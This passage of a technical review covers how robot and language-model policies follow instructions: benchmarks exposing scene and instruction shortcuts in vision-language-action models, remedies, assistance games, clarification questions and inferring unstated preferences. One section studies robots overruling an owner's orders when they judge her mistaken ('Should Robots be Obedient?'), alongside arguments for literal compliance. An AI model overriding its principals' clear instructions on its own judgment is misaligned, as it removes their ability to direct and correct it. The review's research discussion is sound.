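The instructions added only about three points overall on RoboCasa, but the effect varied between tasks. The image-only model did slightly better at putting things into cabinets, drawers and microwaves and then closing them (54 per cent against 50). It did much worse at moving unfamiliar objects from a plate to another container (42 per cent against 59).

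The similar scores show that a good score on RoboCasa is poor evidence that a model follows instructions. They don't show that the model with instructions ignores them, because the two models were trained separately. LIBERO Goal provides better evidence because its ten tasks share the same scene. The image-only model succeeded there about as often as guessing among ten tasks would predict, so the model with instructions must have used them to reach 97.4 per cent.

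Lian and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on recordings of physical robots. The image-only model had a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with instructions. They call these losses comparable, although the image-only model's loss is about 60 per cent higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the image-only model almost never succeeded, while the model with instructions succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

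### Changing the words

A more direct test is to change the command given to a trained robot. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd" in place of the command to put the salad dressing in the basket. The robot made nearly the same movements as before and went for the salad dressing. With the original command, it also grasped a can of alphabet soup that had replaced the dressing, and it grasped at the air when nothing was there. Zhou and colleagues describe these as qualitative observations and don't report how often they occurred.

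Nonsense is a weak test, though. A robot without a usable instruction might reasonably guess that the owner wants the usual task, and still obey a clear request for something else. LIBERO-PRO therefore also includes new requests in familiar scenes. Xu and colleagues ran its tests on tasks in which the robot puts a named object into a basket. The models include π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the success rates are in per cent:

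| Model | Original task | Reworded command | Different object requested | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 99 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 98 | 96 | 1 | 17 |

A robot could get the high scores for reworded commands either by understanding paraphrase or by ignoring every word. The near-zero scores for different objects are also ambiguous, because a robot would fail whether it misinterpreted the new request or ignored it.

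*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a benchmark, BeTTER, that helps to separate these cases. In one task, the robot has to pick up one of two objects, which the command identifies by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The robot has practised reaching for both positions, so a wrong choice isn't a lack of skill. But the test combines commands and layouts in new ways. In training, for instance, "red" went with a downward movement, and in the test the red object is at the top. The table shows how often each model grasped the correct object, in per cent:

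| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

A robot that ignored the command would choose the upper object equally often whether it was told "red" or "blue". If it always grasped something, its two success rates would add up to 100 per cent. GR00T-N1.6 scored only 5 per cent on each colour because it almost always took the wrong object, so it can't have been ignoring the command. Apparently, it had learned to move down when told "red". Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object whatever the command, and π0.5 often stopped before it reached either object.

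Another BeTTER task tests whether robots follow instructions about order. The robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. They succeeded 40 to 75 per cent of the time on these sequences, but only 0 to 15 per cent when told to pack fries and then a drink. They tended to start with the burger, as in every training sequence.

### Going where the object used to be

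GR00T-N1.6 responded to a word in its instruction with a habitual movement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this fault in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, using tasks from LIBERO-PRO. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because a robot may choose the right object and then drop it.

When they swapped the requested object with another one and left the command unchanged, five of the six models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location. π0.5 usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. This doesn't show what led the robots there, since both the scene and the command pointed to that place during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore also kept the scene constant and requested a different object. The two tests together distinguish three kinds of robot:

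| What guides the robot | Same command, object moved | Same scene, new command |
|---|---|---|
| The scene's usual task | Old location | Location for the scene's usual task |
| The command's usual movement | Old location | Where the newly requested object stood in training |
| The requested object | New location | Where the newly requested object stands now |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location for the scene's usual task, a fault that Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had been in training, which the researchers call an instruction shortcut.

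In the corridor, a robot with a scene shortcut goes left whatever the owner says. A robot with an instruction shortcut goes left for "kitchen" and right for "bedroom", even in a flat where the rooms are swapped. Its actions carry as much information about the instruction as those of a robot that looks for the right room, so measuring this information can't reveal the fault.

Zhang and colleagues then examined whether π0.5 had detected the moved object's new location. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much one part of the network's input affects the processing of another. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the word for the bottle to the image region containing it rose from 0 to 30 per cent. So the network had connected the word with the bottle's new location, but the arm usually still went to the old one.

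To find out why, they blocked connections inside the network. The command can influence the movement through the image, when the network uses the words to process the image, or directly, when the part that produces the movement reads the words. Under a stricter rule for counting successes than before, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the path through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct path raised it to 64.

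The model was therefore using information about the object's location, but the direct path often sent the arm to the old place. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct path. Both paths lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict.

### What a test has to hold constant

The usual measure of a policy is its average return over the mix of scenes and instructions it was trained on. If ρ(v, ℓ) is the share of trips that combine scene v with instruction ℓ, and V(v, ℓ) is the policy's value on such trips, this average is:

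J(π) = Σ ρ(v, ℓ) · V(v, ℓ), where the sum runs over all scenes and instructions

Combinations that never occur in training do not affect a robot's score. In the corridor with the light, a robot that steers by the light and one that obeys the owner both score 0.976. They would go in opposite directions if she asked for the bedroom while the light was on, but this case would never come up, however many trips were drawn from the training mix.

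When unusual combinations are merely rare, the average can reveal the fault, but only after many trips. If 95 per cent of the commands are "kitchen", a robot that always goes left has a 36 per cent chance of reaching the right room on 20 trips in a row.

A better test holds the scene constant and changes the instruction, then compares the probabilities π(a | v, ℓ₁) and π(a | v, ℓ₂). If they are the same for every pair of instructions, the policy is instruction-blind in that scene. Testing the corridor robot takes only two trips from the same hall, one for each room. If it always goes left, it will fail one of them.

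If a robot behaves differently when the instruction changes, its policy depends on the instruction, but it may still misinterpret it. Testers also need to check whether the robot chooses the correct object, and whether it still does so after someone moves that object and repeats the command. The new instruction must be possible in the scene and use familiar movements, or the robot may fail only because it lacks the skill.

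### Training the scene part first

Several proposed remedies separate what the scene suggests from what the instruction adds, using Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor, p(a | v), is how likely the action is in this scene before anyone gives a command. The second, p(ℓ | a, v), is how likely the command is if this is the correct action. When 95 per cent of commands are "kitchen", going right has a prior probability of 0.05. But once the owner has said "bedroom", its probability is 0.05 × 1 / 0.05 = 1.

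Xu and colleagues built BayesVLA on this principle. It first learns from images and actions alone which movements are possible in a scene. It then freezes this part and trains additional layers to match the movements to the instruction. For grasping, a pretrained model proposes several grasps, and another network picks the one that fits the command. In a simulated test with varied commands, BayesVLA succeeded 84 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 56 per cent with new ones, compared with 48 and 38 per cent for π0.5. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with a different requested object, it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time.

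The separation explains only part of this gain. A variant with the separation but no special treatment of grasping did slightly worse than π0.5, but better than a variant with neither. Separate training is also subject to the information bound. If the hall light always reveals the command, the scene part learns to steer by the light without error, and the instruction part has nothing left to learn.

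In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to models that combine a pretrained vision and language model with a new component for producing movements. This component usually starts with random weights. They argue that it quickly learns to rely on the scene, and that its early errors damage the pretrained model's language abilities. *APT* therefore pretrains the new component on images and actions while the vision and language model stays fixed, then adds the instructions and trains both together.

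The clearest evidence comes from testing the same design with and without this pretraining stage. The stage raised success from 88 to 98 per cent with familiar objects, and from 56 to 84 per cent with new ones. On a physical robot, APT picked up and placed new objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5.

In the same simulated test, Xu and colleagues now report 84 per cent for π0.5 with familiar objects and 70 per cent with new ones, far above the 48 and 38 per cent in the BayesVLA paper. By these newer figures, BayesVLA has no advantage over π0.5.

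### Rewarding actions that reveal the command

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, adds a training term for how much an action reveals about the instruction:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

In the corridor with 95 per cent "kitchen" commands, going left after "kitchen" earns log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits. Going right after "bedroom" earns log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. The term rewards obeying the rare command much more, and that is where listening matters. The average reward is 0.29 bits, the most the bound allows.

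LangForce raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent in the simulated scenes that looked different from the training recordings, and from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent on RoboCasa. A physical robot picked up and placed the right vegetable in 81 per cent of trials, up from 59 per cent.

It is less clear why the method works, because the program only approximates the term above. The program rewards the network when internal signals meant to represent the action help to predict the instruction. But in this part of the training, those signals depend only on the images, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the images lack.

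### Correcting the movement without retraining

The remedy of Zhang and colleagues, Pathway-Separated Guidance, leaves the trained model unchanged. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. At each step, the method computes the adjustment u three times: normally, with the path through the image partly blocked, and with the direct path blocked. The differences show what each path contributes, u_image and u_direct, and the robot uses:

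u + 5 · u_image − u_direct

The method raised the share of attempts that reached the right object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent on the basket tasks with moved objects, and full success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The method didn't help with the barbecue sauce, which the network had not clearly connected with its name. All these tests were in simulation.

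An older method, CAG, strengthens the influence of the whole instruction, including the direct path. With it, the robot reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21, and usually went for the butter in the soup's old place. Strengthening an instruction's influence can thus make an instruction shortcut worse.

It is hard to rank the remedies, because different groups get very different results on LIBERO-PRO. The table shows average success rates in per cent, over four parts of the benchmark for Xu and colleagues and three for Zhang and colleagues:

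| Method | Objects moved, Xu and colleagues | New request, Xu and colleagues | Objects moved, Zhang and colleagues | New request, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 | 32 | 30 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 | – | – |
| APT | 27 | 28 | 19 | 31 |
| π0.5 with Pathway-Separated Guidance | – | – | 45 | 34 |

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, LangForce did better than π0.5 on new requests but worse when objects had moved, as one would expect if it relied more on the words and less on the scene. APT did better than π0.5 on both. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, APT did worse than π0.5 when objects had moved and about as well on new requests. The missing fourth part of the benchmark can't explain the difference, because π0.5 scored at most 1 per cent on new requests in every part that Xu and colleagues tested.

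Lian and colleagues consider better data the fundamental solution and recommend recording several tasks in the same scene, although replacing existing datasets would be expensive. If the corridor robot's owner asked for both rooms equally often under the same light, the bound would rise from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. But this would prevent only the scene shortcut. Preventing the instruction shortcut would also require recordings from flats with different layouts, because a robot that has always found the kitchen on the left does not need to look for it.

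## Instructions as evidence of what the speaker wants

The remedies for inattentive robots make a robot respond to its instruction, assuming that the instruction determines what the robot should do. In the reward-only case, this assumption is true by definition. If the owner of the corridor robot says "kitchen", the robot earns the reward by entering the kitchen, even if she meant to say "bedroom". The model can't represent her mistake because it doesn't represent what she wants separately from what she says.

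In a rival model, the reward depends on what the robot's owner wants and stays the same however she words her request. The robot can't observe the reward, but her instruction is evidence about it, and so is everything else she does. If every sentence had one meaning and speakers never made mistakes, the robot could learn the reward from one sentence and would behave the same way under both models. Its behaviour differs between them when an instruction is ambiguous, incomplete or wrong.

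### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this model as a game between a human and a robot, which later work usually calls an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player;
- dynamics T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on the actions of both;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, from which chance draws one, θ, at the start;
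- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- the probabilities of each starting state and parameter, and a discount γ.

Only the human sees θ. The robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this robot with one that watches somebody make coffee every morning and ends up wanting coffee itself.

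In the corridor, θ is the room the owner has in mind. The game has the same six pairs of room and wish as the paired process for the reward-only case, but the robot sees only the room in each pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. They also prove that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

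Suppose the owner says u and does a in state s. If her words and actions are independent once we know θ, Bayes' rule changes the robot's belief b to:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u | s, θ) · P(a | s, θ)

For example, the owner says "go to the room with the window", but the kitchen and the bedroom both have one. If she would use this phrase equally often for either room, the robot's belief stays at 50 per cent for each. But she is also carrying a shopping bag. If she carries one 35 per cent of the times she wants the robot in the kitchen, and 15 per cent of the times she wants it in the bedroom, the probability of the kitchen rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70 per cent.

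A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently than she would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as a sign of a strong preference will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

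Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, so it misreads actions meant as signals to the robot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster exact method for solving cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games. In its larger examples, the human also teaches, and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which such reasoning lets the robot determine the goal in a single step. In these games, the human chooses between actions that are equally good for the task, so her choice can serve purely as a signal.

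### Which red key?

An instruction is also evidence of what the speaker wants, and it often makes sense only alongside what the speaker is doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that uses both. In the paper's main test, a person and a robot move around a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. Each key opens doors of its own colour. The person wants one of the gems, and the robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors.

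CLIPS starts from a model of how the person comes to speak:

1. She has a goal g. At first, all goals are equally likely.
2. She works out a joint plan for herself and the robot. The plan is a policy π that usually picks cheap ways to reach the goal, and expensive ones more rarely.
3. She carries out her own part of the plan.
4. At any step she may also speak. She looks some steps ahead in the plan, picks a few of the important actions, and forms a command c from them.
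5. She puts the command into ordinary English, as a sentence u.

A language model supplies the last step. Given a command such as "hand over key 1, which is red" and a few examples, it estimates how likely a person would be to phrase it as "Can you pass me the red key?" Many commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up their probabilities:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π), where the sum runs over all commands c

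It keeps a list of every possible goal with plans for each, and gives each entry a weight w. After each step, it multiplies the weight by the probability of what the person said and did under that plan, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

w ← w · P(u | s, π) · P(a_H | s, π)

This formula leaves out the robot's own actions, even though the plan covers both players. If it included them, a robot that had stood still so far could conclude that the person must have a goal for which she needs no help.

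To choose an action, CLIPS uses a search algorithm to estimate the remaining cost of reaching each goal, weights these costs by the probability it assigns to each goal, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. This sometimes leads it to hedge. In one test problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, because this helps whichever of the two gems she wants.

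In another problem, the person asks for the red key when there are three, and CLIPS works out from her movements which one she needs. She may also ask for one red key when her route has two red doors, and CLIPS then brings two keys. In a simulated household, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the robot has to infer that she wants three of each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with literal followers, which choose a command that fits the sentence without considering the person's goal. When several keys fit, one literal follower picks at random and the other picks the cheapest to fetch. They also tested GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, and 100 people. The table shows the results for 30 problems with gems. Precision is the share of a helper's choices that were right,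 recall is the share of the right choices that it made, and plan length is relative to CLIPS:

| Helper | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, cheapest reading | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
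| Literal, random reading | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

Even a perfect reasoner couldn't reach a probability of 1 here, because some problems don't contain enough information to identify the goal. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words alone. Plans with the literal follower took 1.48 times as long.

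The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current language models. It dates from early 2024, and GPT-4V was given only the final picture of each problem and no examples to learn from. Its score of 0.29 is hardly better than guessing among four gems. CLIPS had the exact rules of the grid and a complete list of goals, and its simulated partner planned in the way that CLIPS is built to expect. The comparison between CLIPS and reduced versions of it is fairer, since they had the same advantages, and it shows that words and actions together identify the goal much better than either does alone.

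### More goals than a list can hold

CLIPS has to go through every goal on its list, which works for four gems or a dozen household tasks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint. Both earn 1 for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one. There are no spoken instructions, so the assistant's only evidence is how the person builds.

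PPO, the standard learning algorithm, produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates the two things that PPO has to learn together. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO, and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

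Real people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

Inferring what a person wants from their instructions depends on a good model of that person. After three minutes, a simulated builder that only maximised reward had finished 79 per cent of a house, while real people had finished 25 per cent. An assistant that expects such a partner will misinterpret a slow or careless one. The most useful simulated person combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

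Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. A second model would play a user with a hidden task, both sides' messages would count as actions, and a judge would score the finished conversation against the task. They expect this to encourage models to ask clarifying questions, because an assistant that guesses the task wrong would lose reward.

### Ask or act

CLIPS can't ask questions. It compares actions as if all uncertainty were about to disappear, so finding out more has no value in its calculations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the ability to ask questions is the next thing to add, since people who are confused by a request usually ask.

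In the corridor example, the shopping bag makes the robot 70 per cent sure that the owner means the kitchen. If it acts on this, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.976, or 0.683. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, its reward is 0.976 minus a penalty for bothering her. With a penalty of 0.1, that leaves 0.876, so it should ask. If its confidence is p, the answer raises its expected reward by (1 − p) × 0.976. This exceeds the penalty, making the question worthwhile, until p reaches about 0.90.

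People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how likely they would be to give various responses to a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three cabinets. The rating for asking a clarifying question was about 20 points out of 100 higher with two options than with one, but a third option made no further difference. The ratings also rose, though by less, when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The corridor rule would produce the same pattern if two options were enough to make asking worthwhile.

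Their model of a related experiment uses expected regret, which is how much a person loses on average by acting now instead of with full information. For the corridor robot this is 0.976 − 0.683 = 0.293, the most it should give up for an answer. In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with the regret instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same calculation to assistants based on language models. Nobody can list everything a user might mean, so their system, REVOIR, approximates each step:

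1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The system estimates the value of its best action given these possibilities.
3. It imagines the user's answers to a question, and estimates how much better it could then act.
4. It asks if the value after the answer, minus the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting now.

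Many earlier methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most, but the answer may not help the agent decide what to do. For example, if the corridor robot asks whether the owner is in a hurry, it learns something about what she wants, but it will turn the same way whatever she answers.

On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A system trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Language models with no such method asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, which suggests that longer reasoning alone doesn't lead to better decisions about asking. Another language model simulated the users in these tests, so how much the questions would annoy a real person is an assumption.

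How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of its judgment, because an agent that always asked would question every vague instruction. *CLEAT* (2026) measures both asking and judgment in a test with vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked about 86 per cent of the vague ones and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. Agents using other methods asked about as often but judged much less accurately.

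Asking also becomes less valuable if the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose that entering the wrong room no longer ends the episode. The owner says "no, the other one", which reduces the payoff by 0.1, and the robot goes back through the hall. A wrong first guess is then worth 0.664 instead of 0. At 70 per cent confidence, acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.976 + 0.3 × 0.664 = 0.882, slightly more than the 0.876 from asking. The robot should now ask only if its confidence is below about 68 per cent. REVOIR likewise often chose not to ask when users could correct its answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to irreversible mistakes.

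### What speakers leave unsaid

Asking questions doesn't help if neither the speaker nor the agent thinks of the problem. In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. A reward for reaching the door is the same whether or not the robot breaks the vase. Alice could add the vase to her instruction, but the list of things a robot should not do on its way to a door is practically endless.

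Shah and colleagues propose that the robot look at the room. Alice has lived there for some time, and the vase is still in one piece, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. For each possible reward θ, the robot considers every past τ that could have led to the present state s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), where the sum runs over all pasts that end in s₀

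It then looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely, and adds it to the reward from the instruction, with a factor λ that sets the balance between them:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_instruction

Suppose a vase in a corridor is still standing after its owner has walked past it ten times. If she didn't care about it, she would knock it over one time in five, and if she did, one time in a hundred. The chance that it would still be standing is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, in the first case and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, in the second. A robot that assigned the two cases equal probability beforehand should now assign a probability of 89 per cent to her caring about the vase.

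They compared the method with following the instruction alone and with two kinds of penalty. One penalises any change to the room, and the other penalises actions that make other states harder to reach:

| Situation | Instruction alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
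| Train needs a battery, which nobody mentions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty for changes led the robot to break the train to stop it from moving. Neither penalty let the robot infer that Alice would want it to use up a battery. The new method did, because one battery was already missing and the train was running.

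Its failure with the distant vase follows from the formula. If Alice never walks near the vase, it will be intact whether or not she cares about it, so the room contains no evidence of her preference. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more possible routes, some of which passed the vase, and avoided breaking it.

These were tiny grids designed to show what the method can and can't do, and the robot knew their dynamics exactly. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the exact calculation with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of evidence about what people want, alongside corrections, rewards and punishments. For instance, a clean carpet beside a paved path suggests that people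 have deliberately kept off the carpet.

Inferred preferences can also conflict with the instruction. If a room already suits Alice, the robot has a reason to leave everything as it is, but an instruction usually asks for a change. In the apple example, the robot starts harvesting although nobody told it to. Shah and colleagues doubt whether this is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

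### When the speaker is wrong

If an instruction is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a human who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out. The human is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. They define the autonomy advantage as the average reward that the robot gains by following its own judgment:

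Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)]

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that Δ, a robot's expected advantage over one that always obeys, is never negative if the robot makes the best use of its evidence. It also proves that such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. Δ can't be negative because obedience is one of the policies open to the robot, so the best policy must do at least as well. The robot gains no advantage from orders it obeys, so any advantage has to come from disobedience.

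Suppose the owner of the corridor robot wants it to go to the kitchen on 95 per cent of trips and to the bedroom on the rest, and that she names the wrong room one time in ten. A literal robot goes to the right room 90 per cent of the time and earns 0.878. When she says "bedroom", the probability that she wants it is only 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32 per cent. A robot that acts on the likelier wish therefore goes to the kitchen whatever she says, and earns 0.927. Its calculation is correct, but it behaves the same way as a robot that has never learned to use instructions.

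Suppose the owner's habits change and she wants each room half the time, but the robot still assumes 95 per cent. The literal robot still earns 0.878, while the other earns 0.488. Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations, where a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an owner might send her robot the long way round because of the vase, but a robot whose model includes only travel time will take this for a mistake.

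Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. A robot whose model has extra features can justify more orders, so it obeys more often, and in the simulations it still gained from its autonomy. Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features, using a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely. This robot should almost always agree with an order considered on its own, because it needs only one set of preferences that would justify it. If it would have refused many of the first ten orders, judging each one alone, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

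### The case for literal compliance

A stronger argument for obedience is that if a robot does what the words mean, its owner can predict what it will do from the words alone. This holds even if the robot's model has no flaws. When the robot goes to the wrong room, she knows that she said the wrong thing, and she can say something else next time. To predict a robot that infers her wishes, she has to know what it believes about her. It may respond to the same sentence by going left on Monday and right on Friday, because it saw her carry a shopping bag in between. Such a robot is also harder to test, since a tester would have to try each instruction with every history that might affect the robot's beliefs.

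Literal compliance also preserves the owner's main way of correcting the robot, which is to give it orders. If the robot that expects "kitchen" is wrong about her habits, it treats each order for the bedroom as a slip of the tongue. It might revise its beliefs after enough such orders, but until then she can't get it into the bedroom by asking.

The owner may also be entitled to decide where her robot goes in her own home, even when she decides badly. The autonomy advantage measures only the results of actions, so a robot that correctly overrules her appears strictly better than one that obeys. Many people would object to an assistant who regularly did this, even if they admitted that the assistant had been right. Including a preference for being obeyed in the reward could address this objection, but the robot's model may omit that preference, and the robot would then disobey more than it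 should.

Milli and colleagues object that a car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving. This is a good argument against obeying everyone, but not against obeying the owner, because the child has no authority over the car.

Many instructions have no single literal meaning, which is a problem for literal compliance. If there are three red keys, "the red key" doesn't identify one, so even a literal follower has to choose, and it often chooses badly if it ignores the speaker's goal. Considering her goal helps to establish what she said without overruling her. The arguments from predictability and authority have much less force against this kind of inference, because they are strongest when an instruction is clear and the robot thinks it is a mistake.

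In that case, the robot can ask for confirmation. Suppose the corridor robot goes to the kitchen when it hears "kitchen", but when it hears "bedroom", it asks "are you sure?" and follows the owner's answer. Each question reduces its reward by 0.1. If she wants the kitchen 95 per cent of the time, it earns 0.957, more than either the literal robot or the one that overrules her. If her habits change and it doesn't notice, it earns 0.877, almost the same as the literal robot, but she now has to answer a question on every second trip.

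## Language-model agents: several speakers and instructions that change

The corridor robot receives its owner's command through a microphone and observes the rooms through a camera. A language model has no such division, because it receives nearly everything as text. For example, a program that handles a clerk's mailbox reads the rules of the company that built it, the clerk's request and the emails, some of which also contain requests. In the reward-only case, the instruction ℓ is a parameter already separate from the state. For the mail program, the modeller has to decide which parts of the text belong in ℓ, which part takes priority when they conflict, and what happens if the clerk changes her mind partway through.

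### One reply, many words, many steps

The simplest model has one prompt and one reply. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of over five hundred works, describe it as a degenerate Markov decision process. The only state is the prompt, the only action is the whole reply, and the episode then ends. Decision theorists call this a contextual bandit, a one-step decision with a context. For a prompt x and a reply y, training maximises the average reward:

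J(π) = E[R(y, x)], where the user supplies x and the policy π(y | x) supplies y

The survey writes the reward as r(y), which is enough for a single fixed prompt. With many prompts, the reward must also depend on the prompt x, as Dilkes and colleagues write it. The prompt then contains both the instruction ("Translate this letter") and the state (the letter itself), and the model doesn't separate them. The model also has only one step, so there are no dynamics for different instructions to share.

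Language models actually write their replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process in which:

- the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁);
- the action is the next token yₜ;
- the transition adds that token to the text;
- the reward comes only at the end.

For a language-model agent, the prompt is part of the state, as in the paired process of states and instructions. Each state contains its full prompt, so different prompts never lead to the same state. The model can therefore generalise between prompts only by representing similar texts in similar ways.

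The bandit model and the token model assign the same probability to a reply, because π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. The bandit model treats a reply as one choice among all of these. The token model treats it as 100 choices among 50,000 tokens, and only this model lets us ask which part of the reply earned the reward.

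The mail program also acts on the world by searching the mailbox, opening messages and sending replies. Zhang and colleagues model such agents as partially observable Markov decision processes whose actions include writing text and using tools. The agent may get a reward for finishing the task and smaller rewards for progress.

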